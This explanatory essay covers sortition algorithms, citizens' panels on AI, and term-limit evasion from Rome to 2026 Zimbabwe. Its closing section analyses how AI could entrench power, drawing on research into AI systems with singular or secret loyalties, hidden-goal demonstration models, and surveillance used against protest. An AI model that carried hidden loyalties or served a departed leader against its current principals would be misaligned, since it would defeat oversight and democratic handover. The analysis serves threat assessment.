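Older selection software picked people one at a time and tried to avoid breaking a quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that this could leave some volunteers with almost no chance of being chosen. They developed LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes the lowest selection probability as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on.

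A tiny panel on AI illustrates the difference. It has two seats. One member must be worried about AI and the other not, and one must use AI at work and the other not. Eight people volunteer:

- three worried users
- one unworried non-user
- two worried non-users
- two unworried users

A worried user can serve only with the unworried non-user, which allows three pairs, and a worried non-user can serve only with an unworried user, which allows four more.

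| Method | Each worried user | The unworried non-user | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one person, then a partner who fits | 17% | 50% | 25% |
| Draw one of the seven valid pairs | 14% | 43% | 29% |
| LEXIMIN | 20% | 60% | 20% |

To find the LEXIMIN result, let *p* be the probability of choosing a pair that includes the unworried non-user. Each worried user then has a chance of *p*/3, and each of the other four has a chance of (1 − *p*)/2. Raising *p* increases the first chance and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at *p* = 0.6. Everyone then has at least a 20 per cent chance. The unworried non-user has a 60 per cent chance because the quotas make him hard to replace.

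In practice, there are too many possible panels to list, since 100 people can be chosen from 1,000 in more than 10¹³⁹ ways. LEXIMIN instead builds a small collection of valid panels, adding one at a time until no further panel would make the probabilities fairer, and then draws from that collection.

Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real panels. In one, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assembly members, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

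### Volunteers who lie to get a seat

Quotas rely on what volunteers say about themselves, and some answers are impossible to check. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a ten-seat climate panel that reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has a chance of about 8 per cent. If she claims to be less concerned, she competes with four others for two seats, which raises her chance to 40 per cent and may take a seat from someone the quota was meant to include.

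LEXIMIN can make lying even more rewarding. Suppose the pool for the earlier two-seat AI panel instead has 98 worried users, two worried non-users, two unworried users and no unworried non-users. No worried user can serve, because each would need an unworried non-user as a partner. If one of them pretends to be an unworried non-user, the other 97 can serve. LEXIMIN then puts the liar on the panel about 98 per cent of the time to give each of the 97 about a 1 per cent chance.

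The study proves that such gains can persist however large the pool becomes. In all eight real datasets the researchers examined, an alternative algorithm that limits the highest selection probabilities gave at least one honest volunteer no chance of being selected. They recommend using larger pools with an algorithm that keeps high selection probabilities down, and setting fewer quotas on characteristics that strongly affect who volunteers.

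Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, looked for a compromise. Their algorithm, Goldilocks, chooses the probabilities that minimise

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

The first term grows when someone is almost certain to get a seat, and the second grows when someone has almost no chance of one. In the eight-person example, Goldilocks would cut the unworried non-user's chance from 60 to about 43 per cent, but it would also cut each worried user's chance from 20 to about 14 per cent. Baharav and Flanigan found that, on most of the real data, Goldilocks nearly matched the best achievable results for both the highest and the lowest chances of selection.

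The newest approach, which resembles the middle row of the table, is to choose with equal probability among all panels that satisfy the quotas. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents a program that did this for 78 of 86 real selection problems. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, no method can do much better at limiting what volunteers gain by lying. The approach tends to be less fair to individual volunteers than LEXIMIN, but its results are as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes it harder to bribe members in advance. It also leaves the organisers no choices to make once the quotas are set.

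Organisers can also let the public watch the draw, by publishing an anonymised list of, say, 1,000 valid panels and using a lottery machine to pick one. Anyone can count how many panels include a given volunteer. In Florence, a public draw of this kind would have revealed that the same few names kept appearing.

None of these methods protects the earlier steps. Somebody still decides which characteristics have quotas and who receives an invitation. An organiser who wanted a panel friendly to AI companies could set a quota for people who work with technology and none for people who have lost jobs to it. The panel could then be skewed even if the final draw was perfectly fair, as happened in Florence once the bags were full of the names of Medici supporters.

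### What citizens' panels on AI have decided

Several writers want randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) propose a global assembly that would agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies would write detailed policies. They suggest that the United Nations commission the global assembly and that former assembly members help run it. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that choosing people by lot would rotate responsibility for AI among a wider group than company owners, experts and politicians, but says it has no active project on the subject.

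The panels companies have actually held had much less power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) rates such efforts by how much authority the organiser gives up.

| Level | What the public process can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Advise |
| 2 | Make a decision that takes effect unless the organiser vetoes it by a set procedure |
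| 3 | Make a binding decision |
| 4 | Make binding decisions that set conditions trigger automatically |
| 5 | Also control when and how such processes take place |

In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. The company edited the results, trained a research model on them, and later used one of the clauses to train a released model. Meta has held Community Forums on AI with participants meant to represent the public. In one of its earlier forums, 6,000 randomly selected users discussed bullying in virtual worlds. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's project and Meta's AI forums at level 1.

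Meta gave its Oversight Board, a group of selected experts, binding power to decide whether individual posts should stay up. The board's broader policy opinions are only advice, and Meta did not design it to represent the public. The company's more representative forums could only advise.

Governments have been similarly cautious. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI. Ministers did not have to follow their recommendations. Ireland's assemblies were also advisory, but politicians put some of their proposals to binding national referendums. Neither the Belgian panel nor the company forums led to a binding public vote.

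An advisory panel can't prevent entrenchment at an AI company, because its members don't replace anyone in power. The company chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer, so its executives have as much power after the panel as before. The lack of scandals around these panels is weak evidence that a powerful one would resist capture. Owen and Smith point out that citizens' assemblies may have escaped outside pressure partly because they have had so little influence.

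A level 3 panel would be a better test. A company could commit in advance, by contract, to follow a panel's decision on one narrow question, such as whether its chatbot may try to change users' political opinions. An outside body would have to write the question and run the draw, or the company would still control the process.

### Whether the case for lot is also a case for AI

Slater argues that anyone persuaded by Guerrero should consider handing the legislature's job to a machine. Guerrero recommends lottocracy partly because it would produce laws that are good and follow the public's wishes. Slater imagines an AI system called Landru that does better on both counts, and argues that it should rule if nothing else matters. Landru constantly surveys the whole population, gives everyone's views equal weight and updates policy at once. Legislators chosen by lot would need months to learn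 a subject on which Landru already has the information.

This suggests to Slater that public authorisation matters too. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer might have chosen the same furniture but can still object to not being asked. Likewise, a society governs itself only if it authorises important decisions regularly and with some understanding of the reasons. A vote every 50 years on whether to keep Landru would probably not be enough.

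By this standard, an allotted assembly and an AI system could both propose laws as long as the public approved them. An allotted assembly can explain its reasons to voters before a referendum. An AI system would have to do the same, so Slater would allow it to draft policy only if people could find out why it chose one option over another. The explanation would also have to be accurate, because an AI system can produce a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

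Slater's comparison is less convincing on capture, which was one of Guerrero's main reasons for using a lottery. An outsider who wants to control a legislature of 300 randomly chosen citizens has to win over many of them and start again as they leave. Controlling Landru might only require winning over whoever writes its instructions or chooses its training data. Slater sets this problem aside by assuming that Landru works as intended. He also acknowledges that Guerrero never claimed that good and responsive laws were all that mattered.

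The argument for choosing officeholders by lot is weaker for AI decision-makers than for citizens. Each newly drawn citizen is independent of the last, whereas a new version of Landru might not be independent of the one it replaces. Drawing at random among AI systems from different suppliers would help only if the systems did not share the same faults.

### Who briefs the members

Citizens' panels are likely to use AI even if it does not replace them. Landemore and colleagues want assemblies to use it to help members understand the issues and discuss them more efficiently. A bus driver with a few weekends to learn about data protection could ask an AI assistant questions she might be embarrassed to ask a professor. If Gat is right that inexperienced members fall under the control of professionals, a good assistant might make them more independent.

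Relying on AI briefings could also give one supplier influence over every member. In a traditional assembly, an advisory board selects witnesses from different sides, and members can watch them disagree. An AI briefing may instead present a single summary, with someone having already chosen which disagreements to mention. Because members are new to the subject, they would find it hard to notice what is missing. The conflict of interest is obvious if the panel is deciding how to regulate the company that supplies the briefing.

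Rotation makes this worse in one way. Members of a permanent committee might learn over several years that a system always understates a certain risk, but members who serve for 25 days never see enough briefings to spot the pattern. The next group then starts with no knowledge of the earlier briefings. An assembly could pass on a written record of the errors each group found, but whoever kept it would become permanent staff.

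Choosing members by lot offers an unusually good way to check whether AI briefings are steering an assembly. Organisers could divide the assembly at random into groups, brief each with a different AI system or with human experts, and take a preliminary vote before the groups meet. Because chance decided who joined each group, a large difference in the votes would suggest that the briefings had influenced them. If 70 per cent of one group of 50 supported a rule and 45 per cent of another did, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 tries. The full assembly could then hear both briefings and ask why they led to different conclusions. The check would fail if every briefing leaned the same way, so at least one group should work without AI.

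## How leaders get around term limits

The last of the five premises is that officeholders obey the rule. The Roman Republic had some of the strictest rotation rules of any large state, and it still ended in one-man rule.

### Rome's exceptions

Rome's two consuls shared its highest regular office for one year. A law traditionally dated to 342 BC required a ten-year gap before anyone held the same office again. Romans often ignored it in the early decades, and some historians doubt the date. Around 151 BC Rome banned second consulships, and in 81 BC it restored the ten-year gap.

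The best-known exception is Gaius Marius. In 105 BC Germanic tribes destroyed a large Roman army in southern Gaul, and frightened voters elected Marius consul for 104 BC, only three years after his first term, and then for each of the next four years. He had defeated the tribes by the end of 101 BC, so the emergency doesn't explain the last of these terms. But he then left office. (He became consul for the seventh time in 86 BC, after he and his allies had taken Rome by force, and died within weeks.)

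Rome also let generals keep their commands after their year in office. It first did so in 326 BC, so that a consul could finish a siege. By the first century BC, the popular assembly was granting commands for several years. In 67 BC Pompey received three years to fight pirates. Julius Caesar later received five years in Gaul and neighbouring provinces, and a second law added another five. His soldiers came to depend on him for plunder and the hope of land.

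In January 49 BC the Senate ordered Caesar to give up his army, and he marched it into Italy instead. He had been consul in 59 BC and wanted to be consul again in 48 BC, after the required gap, so he was not trying to evade the limit on consulships. He turned to the dictatorship, an emergency office traditionally limited to six months, only when he was winning the civil war. He took it for ten years in 46 BC and for life early in 44 BC, weeks before a group of senators killed him. His dictatorship for life was therefore more a result of his power than a cause of it.

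Niccolò Machiavelli, in his *Discourses on Livy* (1531), blamed the extended commands for the fall of the Roman Republic. He argued that they left fewer Romans with experience of leading armies, and that soldiers who served under one man for years became his followers. The historian Erich Gruen disagreed, arguing in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974) that Rome's institutions were still working in the 50s BC and that the civil war destroyed a republic that was not already in decay. Historians also dispute whether Marius made armies more loyal to their generals by recruiting men without land, or was continuing an existing practice.

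Machiavelli's explanation fits Caesar better than it fits Sulla, who marched on Rome in 88 BC during his first consulship, after the assembly had given his next command to Marius. A general evidently did not need a long command to turn an army against the state. But ten years in Gaul gave Caesar wealth and experienced troops that no consul could have gathered in one year. The extended commands probably did more damage than Marius's repeated terms, because the term limits covered offices in Rome while much of the power lay with armies in the provinces.

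Caesar's heir Augustus held the consulship every year from 31 to 23 BC, then gave it up and ruled through other legal powers. Consuls kept changing, usually at least once a year, for more than five centuries, but as in Florence under the Medici, rotating the office did not transfer power.

### Five ways to stay

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, examines what presidents did on 234 occasions in 106 countries when their last permitted term was due to end between 2000 and August 2018. A president who evaded one limit and then reached another counts twice.

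Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts to get around a term limit among 234 presidents. They put the share of presidents who tried at about a third, but 60 out of 234 is 26 per cent, and Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutional End Games*, cite the same research for a figure of roughly 25 per cent. When Versteeg and colleagues leave out the strongest democracies, they put the share at about half.

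| Main strategy | What the president does | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the constitution to remove or loosen the limit | 40 | 25 |
| Courts | Gets judges to rule that the limit does not apply | 6 | 5 |
| Faithful agent | Installs a successor he expects to control | 6 | 2 |
| New constitution | Replaces the constitution and restarts the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Delay | Postpones the election | 3 | 3 |
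| Total | | 60 | 40 |

All nine presidents who used more than one strategy succeeded. Angola's José Eduardo dos Santos was due to leave in 2002, the year a long civil war ended. He kept postponing the election until 2012, each time saying that the country needed longer to prepare. Meanwhile, Angola adopted a new constitution that reset his term count, and he retired in 2017.

The success rates don't show which strategy works best, because presidents choose the one that suits their position. Amending the constitution usually takes a supermajority, so a president without one may have to try something else. A president needs a war or some other crisis to make a delay believable.

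Deciding what counts as a failed attempt also takes judgement. Versteeg and colleagues include Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who dropped an amendment the day before parliament was due to receive it. They leave out Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who admitted he had wanted to stay but said he never tried because he knew he would fail.

A term limit can work without the leader trying to get around it, as Rawlings's case shows. Most presidents in the data left on time, but some may have wanted to retire or expected to lose. Versteeg and colleagues knew of no study that had estimated how many leave because of the limit.

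### Why protesters stopped more attempts than judges

None of the leaders behind the 60 attempts simply ignored the constitution, whereas Ginsburg and colleagues had counted nine earlier leaders who did, between 1870 and 1993. Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts, so most of these later leaders depended on looking legitimate.

Term limits are also unusually hard to break quietly, because anyone can count a leader's terms, while lawyers can argue for years about whether a government has violated freedom of speech. China's government routinely violates the free-speech clause in its constitution without amending it. Yet in 2018, five years before Xi Jinping would have reached the limit on presidential terms, it amended the constitution to remove that limit, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in the legislature.

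A president who goes through legal procedures might seem easy for judges to stop, but they rarely do. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe, and he stepped down even though some polls put his approval near 90 per cent. In Niger, the Constitutional Court ruled against Mamadou Tandja's plan to stay, so he dissolved the court and held his referendum anyway. (The army overthrew him months later.)

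Courts also halted attempts in two other cases that Versteeg and colleagues describe, although they call the Colombian court the only one ever to have done so. In Guyana, the Caribbean Court of Justice reversed a ruling that would have removed the term limit. In Guatemala, President Álvaro Colom's wife divorced him so that she could run to succeed him despite a ban on presidents' relatives, but the Supreme Court kept her off the ballot.

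Courts more often help the president. They played some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. In 2015, for instance, Burundi's Constitutional Court accepted that Pierre Nkurunziza's first term did not count because parliament rather than the voters had chosen him.

Of the 15 amendments that failed, 12 failed because of popular resistance. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had a majority in both chambers and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. The Senate passed an amendment allowing presidents to run again. Protesters then set fire to part of the Congress building, one protester died, and the Catholic Church joined the opposition. Cartes announced in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción that he would not run.

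Versteeg and colleagues suggest two reasons why presidents misjudge their chances of getting around term limits. People living under a repressive government may hide what they think of it, so the president doesn't know how unpopular he is. An amendment also gives opponents who agree on little else something to oppose together. In Malawi in 2002, an amendment to abolish the limit failed by three votes. Bakili Muluzi's party then proposed a single extra term, which should have been easier to pass. But by then churches, students, business people and foreign donors had organised against him, and the new proposal died in committee.

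These cases explain why attempts to get around term limits fail. To know how often protest stops such attempts, researchers would also need to count the ones that succeeded despite large protests. Burundi, for example, had mass protests and an attempted coup in 2015, and Nkurunziza still won his third term.

### Faithful agents, and why Medvedev was one

Four of the six presidents who relied mainly on a faithful agent failed. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. One of the two successes is also doubtful. Heydar Aliyev of Azerbaijan passed the presidency to his son in 2003, but he was already seriously ill and died within two months, so he had little chance to control anyone.

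Versteeg and colleagues count a successor as an intended agent only if people in the country widely see that person as easy to control. Their count may therefore miss departing presidents who discreetly controlled a successor who seemed independent.

A leader who tries to keep power through a chosen successor needs that person to win office and then stay loyal. If each step has a 60 per cent chance of success, the plan works only 36 per cent of the time. Kenya's Daniel arap Moi chose Uhuru Kenyatta, who had little political experience, because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior members of the party, angry at being passed over, joined the opposition, and Kenyatta lost the 2002 election.

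Successors who win office have their own reasons to break away. Dixon and Landau describe how Juan Manuel Santos won Colombia's presidency in 2010 with Uribe's support, then made peace with the guerrillas Uribe had fought and restored a one-term limit. In Ecuador, Lenín Moreno won in 2017 as Rafael Correa's chosen successor. Within a year he had held a referendum that brought back term limits and stopped Correa from returning. In both countries, the new president controlled appointments and policy, and the old one had little left to offer or threaten him with. (An AI system built to obey the departing leader might not break away as these men did.)

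Dmitry Medvedev also had a president's legal powers, but Vladimir Putin could still offer and threaten a great deal. Russia limited presidents to two consecutive terms. When Putin reached that limit in 2008, he endorsed Medvedev, who had never won an election before and owed his victory to Putin's popularity. Putin became prime minister, the formal head of government, and also led the ruling party.

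Russian officials knew that Putin could be president again in four years. They could expect a reward for staying loyal to him and risked punishment in 2012 if they sided with Medvedev against him. Medvedev gained some support from economic liberals and foreign governments, but not enough to seek a second term against Putin's wishes. During Medvedev's presidency, Russia also lengthened future presidential terms from four years to six, and Putin was the first to serve a longer term.

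Putin returned to the presidency in 2012. When he approached the limit again, he had the constitution amended in 2020 to disregard his earlier terms, which allowed him to stay until 2036.

### The latest cases

According to Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026), in at least 36 countries the current head of state has changed the rules to remain in power or benefited from such changes. One of them is Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who said on taking power in 1986 that Africa's problem was leaders "who want to overstay in power", and who was still president in 2026.

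More than 85 per cent of these leaders govern countries that Freedom House, a US group that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes as Not Free, and the rest govern Partly Free countries. Free institutions probably help to enforce limits, but a country can also lose its Free rating because its president has dismantled the checks on his power. The figure of 36 also can't show whether evasion is becoming more common, because it leaves out leaders who reached a limit and left.

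El Salvador's constitution used to bar presidents from serving two terms in a row. In 2021 legislators allied with President Nayib Bukele replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and the new judges allowed him to run again. He won easily in 2024. The following year the legislature abolished the limit and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six.

In Togo, Faure Gnassingbé moved the president's power to an office without term limits. A constitution adopted in 2024 made the presidency largely ceremonial and gave executive power to a head of government chosen by parliament. Gnassingbé, who had been president since 2005, took the new post in May 2025. Putin had needed a loyal president to make a similar arrangement work, but Togo's constitution formally gives the head of government executive power.

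Zimbabwe kept its two-term limit but lengthened the terms. President Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had publicly promised to leave in 2028, signed amendments in July 2026 that extend terms from five years to seven, keep him in office until 2030, and abolish direct presidential elections. In The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote* (2026), human rights lawyer Doug Coltart warns that lawmakers might now renew their own mandate "without ever returning to the electorate".

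A supermajority requirement offers little protection if the government can choose part of its opposition. Zimbabwe's amendment to extend President Mnangagwa's term needed 54 votes in the Senate. His party had 33 seats, and 20 traditional leaders and representatives of disabled people usually voted with it, leaving the party one vote short. Opposition senators supplied the rest, and the amendment passed 75 to four. According to The Zimbabwean's *Senate passes constitutional amendments to extend Mnangagwa’s term* (2026), the politician Sengezo Tshabangu had taken control of the main opposition party with help from the ruling party and the courts, and had filled vacant seats with his own supporters.

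Zimbabwe's Constitutional Court dismissed early challenges to the term extension in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). In November it heard two more and reserved judgment. Lawyers argued that parliament had broken its own procedures and that the extension should not apply to the president and legislators now in office.

In the United States, Donald Trump has only talked about staying beyond his term limit. In October 2026 he said he believed he had the right to run for a third term (von Lehe, 2026, *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power*). His former strategist Steve Bannon has said they are working on "a couple of alternatives". Versteeg and colleagues did not count Trump's earlier jokes as an attempt because they look for concrete steps, such as a formal amendment or a court case.

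The American limit is hard to remove because three-quarters of the states must approve any amendment. The legal scholar Akhil Amar has proposed a way around it, in which a president and vice-president repeatedly swap jobs and one of them holds power for up to 16 years. But several legal experts told Roll Call that Trump's talk of another term would not hold up under serious legal examination.

Even talk of another term can discourage rivals, who have less reason to prepare for an open contest if the president might stay. A professor quoted by Roll Call says that Franklin Roosevelt's hedging about a third term left other Democrats "frozen" in 1940.

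### Whether leaders obey a temporary ban more readily

Dixon and Landau think lifetime bans invite evasion. A president who can never return has little to lose by trying to stay in office, while one who can run again in a few years may prefer to leave with a good reputation. They therefore recommend limits only on consecutive terms. About 15 per cent of the presidential and semi-presidential constitutions they surveyed clearly use such limits.

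Suppose a president values another term now at 1 and a failed attempt to stay at −0.5, because failure would ruin his reputation and end his career. Under a lifetime ban, leaving quietly is worth 0, so he tries to stay if his chance of success is above one in three.

Now suppose he can run again after one term out of office. In Latin America, former presidents who ran again between 1998 and 2006 won about 40 per cent of the time, according to research that Dixon and Landau cite. If a later term is worth 0.7 to him because he has to wait for it, the chance to return is worth 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. He then tries to stay only if his chance of success is above 52 per cent. The temporary ban discourages presidents whose chances are between 33 and 52 per cent, but not those who are likely to succeed, who may well be the more dangerous ones. (Apart from the 40 per cent, these numbers are invented.)

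The same research suggests that a break from office weakens an incumbent's advantage. Sitting Latin American presidents won re-election between 83 and 90 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as former presidents. During the break, voters may find they no longer need the old leader, and other politicians have time to build a following.

Dixon and Landau admit that their examples are not a proper test of the theory. In Ecuador, Correa faced large protests in 2015 and agreed that his amendment abolishing term limits would take effect only after the 2017 election. He probably expected to return later. In Panama, Ricardo Martinelli left office in 2014 and could run again after sitting out two terms. Even with that option, he had first tried to amend the constitution and then to appoint friendly judges, and he gave up only when his own party and the public resisted.

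Bukele fits their explanation less well. They expect younger presidents to be more willing to wait, but he was 40 when the judges let him run again. They also recognise that a very popular president may prefer a nearly certain victory now, and this seems to have mattered more in El Salvador.

Correa's defeat also undermines the incentive to step down. He left office because he expected to return, but his successor changed the rules to keep him out. Presidents who know this have reason to worry that a temporary ban could become permanent.

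A president can protect himself against this by choosing a more obedient successor. The main argument against limits that bar only consecutive terms is that they give a former president reason to keep others weak. The political scientist John Carey, whom Dixon and Landau quote, argues that a former president who may run again will damage his own party by holding back anyone who could replace him. He concludes that if a constitution limits re-election at all, the ban should be permanent. Russia's experience supports his view, since the prospect of Putin's return helped keep Medvedev obedient. A leader under a lifetime ban can still install a placeholder, but he has less to promise the people he wants to control because he can never return to office.

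The choice therefore depends on whether the greater danger is that a president will defy a lifetime ban or control a successor under a temporary one. A temporary ban makes more sense where parties and courts are strong enough to let a new president become independent, but their strength also makes a lifetime ban easier to enforce. Where parties and courts are weak, presidents are more likely to do either.

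Dixon and Landau would reduce the second danger by temporarily barring former presidents from other powerful posts, including party leadership, and barring their close relatives from running to succeed them. They also suggest a longer break, such as the two terms Panama requires. The ban on other posts would have kept Putin from becoming prime minister in 2008, and a two-term break would have made officials wait at least eight years for his return. The family rule would have made no difference because Medvedev was not a relative.

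## How AI could keep power in place after its holder leaves

Juan Manuel Santos and Lenín Moreno could turn against the presidents who had chosen them because officials and soldiers took orders from the new president. A ruler who has left office keeps his power only if enough people still cooperate with him, as Russian officials did with Putin. AI could make much of that cooperation unnecessary. It could therefore undermine three premises of the case for rotation: that the person who leaves office is the one who holds power, that the successor is independent, and that leaders obey the rule.

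### A government staff that obeys one person

Any ruler's staff may refuse an order, carry it out slowly or leak it to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, well beyond what AI could do in April 2025. If such systems replaced most government staff, a leader could insist on versions that put his instructions first. Forethought calls this singular loyalty. Loyalty here means only that the system follows the leader's orders when orders conflict.

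This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants them to obey him. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. The designers would struggle to get this right even in peacetime, because leaders have legitimate authority and the law is often unclear.

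*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that American presidents could gain much of this control with far weaker AI. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, thinks practical difficulties have always limited presidents more than the Constitution has. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and no president can know what they are all doing. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would give orders as president and see nothing happen.

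Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies could use it to check that every memo fits the president's priorities. The model could also produce a presidential opinion on matters the president has never considered, such as organic food labels, and aides could keep it accurate by checking a sample of its answers with him. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Sorting emails is a much smaller task than running an agency, but O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" eventually, under this administration or another.

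What happens to AI systems at the end of a term depends on whether they obey the office or the person. An AI workforce that obeys whoever is president would pass to the new president on inauguration day. Rotation would then transfer power more completely than it does now, when human staff may stay loyal to their old boss. But each president would also be much stronger while in office and would have less to fear from refusing to leave.

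If an AI workforce obeys a named person, his successor gets the title and the official residence, but her orders have no effect, as Truman predicted would happen to Eisenhower. A model trained on one president's preferences falls between a workforce loyal to the person and one loyal to the office. The next president could retrain it, but until she did, thousands of routine decisions would still follow her predecessor's wishes. DiNapoli (2026), in a reply to Rozenshtein, argues that a model run from the Oval Office could reshape presidential records as well as decisions. At the handover, it would matter a great deal whether such a model belonged to the president personally or to the office.

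### Loyalties that survive a change of leader

Forethought also describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. A new president would find these harder to notice than a staff that openly obeyed the old one. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI project the person most likely to create such systems. If a company had replaced most of its engineers with AI, few people would be left to notice its chief executive doing this. The company might then sell its products to a ministry or an army that believed it was buying ordinary software.

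An election would not remove such a loyalty, because the system never served the government. Dismissing the chief executive might not help either, unless the company found out what he had done. A hidden loyalty could also pass from one generation of models to the next.

Researchers have trained demonstration models that hide their aims until a particular condition is met. These laboratory exercises prove that such systems are possible, but they were far from a plot to control a government. Forethought wrote in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that anyone who tried to build it into a prominent system would have found it very hard to keep secret. It expects secrecy to become easier as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Detection methods should improve too, so a lot depends on whether auditors have tools and access as good as the developer's.

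Departing leaders have rarely had human agents as reliable as an AI agent could be, because a human agent had to win an election and then stay loyal. An AI agent can work in the office whoever wins, and it has no career to advance by siding with the new president. Even if the successor is honest and determined to go her own way, the AI in her office might still serve her predecessor. Choosing the successor by lot wouldn't help, because a harbour master drawn at random from all qualified captains would still depend on the program that assigns berths, and that program might still follow the previous master's instructions.

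A former leader who relies on an AI system faces some difficulties that one who relies on human officials does not. He must either stay in contact with the system or rely on it to work out what he would want. His successor could accidentally cut him off by changing the passwords or the supplier. He also has to trust the company that built the system. If they fell out, he might find that the system had served the company all along.

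### What carry-over does to short terms

The earlier model of capture assumed that every official starts a term free of outside influence. AI makes that assumption much less reliable. Let *q* be the carry-over at each handover (*c* in the earlier formula).

As before, outsiders capture a free officeholder at a rate of λ per year, and she stays captured until her term of *T* years ends. The chance that an officeholder who starts free is still free at the end is

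*E* = e^(−λ*T*)

Suppose a share *p* of all terms start captured. The share that end captured is then 1 − (1 − *p*)*E*, because the office ends free only if it started free and stayed free. A fraction *q* of those captured offices pass the capture on, so in the long run *p* must equal *q* times that share. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = *q*(1 − *E*) / (1 − *qE*)

Averaging over the whole term, as before, gives

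captured share = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *E*) / (λ*T*)

With λ at 0.1, or one capture every ten years on average, the results are as follows.

| Length of term | No carry-over (*q* = 0) | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 13% | 49% |
| 4 years | 18% | 38% | 79% |
| 8 years | 31% | 56% | 88% |
| 20 years | 57% | 77% | 95% |

Without carry-over, cutting terms from eight years to four reduces the captured share from 31 to 18 per cent. With carry-over at 0.9, the same cut reduces it only from 88 to 79 per cent. A city with four-year terms would then gain far more by lowering carry-over to 0.5, which would reduce the share to 38 per cent. To reach 18 per cent by shortening terms alone, it would have to replace its harbour master about every 12 weeks, and the Medici came to dominate Florence even though terms there lasted only two months.

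AI staff could make capture rarer and still increase the captured share. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems under human control don't take bribes, which might make an office harder to capture. But if AI cuts the rate of capture, λ, from 0.1 to 0.02 and raises carry-over from 0 to 0.9, the captured share under four-year terms rises from 18 to 43 per cent, because each capture lasts through many handovers.

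All these rates are invented, and nobody has measured carry-over for an office that runs on AI. The model also assumes that no one discovers a captured office during a term. Each successor has a chance to find a hidden loyalty, so a carry-over of 0.9 may be too pessimistic for countries with good auditors and a free press.

### Protest under surveillance

Popular resistance has stopped more attempts to get around term limits than judges have. Its strength depends on how much a leader loses when people stop cooperating and how easily he can stop them from organising, and AI could change both.

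A strike hurts a government that needs the strikers' work. Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to lose much of their force if AI systems can do that work instead. Soldiers' reluctance to obey illegal orders matters even more. It has long protected citizens from rulers, but a government with enough autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers' consent. It wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because many coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

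Surveillance could stop protests before they start. Governments have many more laws than they can enforce, and Rozenshtein argues that a shortage of staff has protected people from full enforcement. His example is a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and sends out enforcement orders automatically. A leader who wants to stay in power could use such a system selectively against people who organise protests, since almost all of them have broken some minor rule about taxes, permits or parking.

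A government could also flood the public with its own account of events. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027. A parent in Ohio who worries about crime sees messages saying that the investigation threatens police funding, while her neighbour, a law student, sees messages saying that it violates due process. The messages only have to keep the two from joining forces, as very different groups did against Bakili Muluzi in Malawi. They don't have to persuade either person that the president is innocent.

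AI could also give leaders a better excuse to postpone an election. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 continuing national emergencies in the United States, and expects AI-enabled attacks on power grids and banks to make the country feel permanently under threat. A president who faced a real cyberattack every few months would find it easier to justify a delay than José Eduardo dos Santos did in Angola, particularly if the president's own AI systems assessed how serious each attack was.

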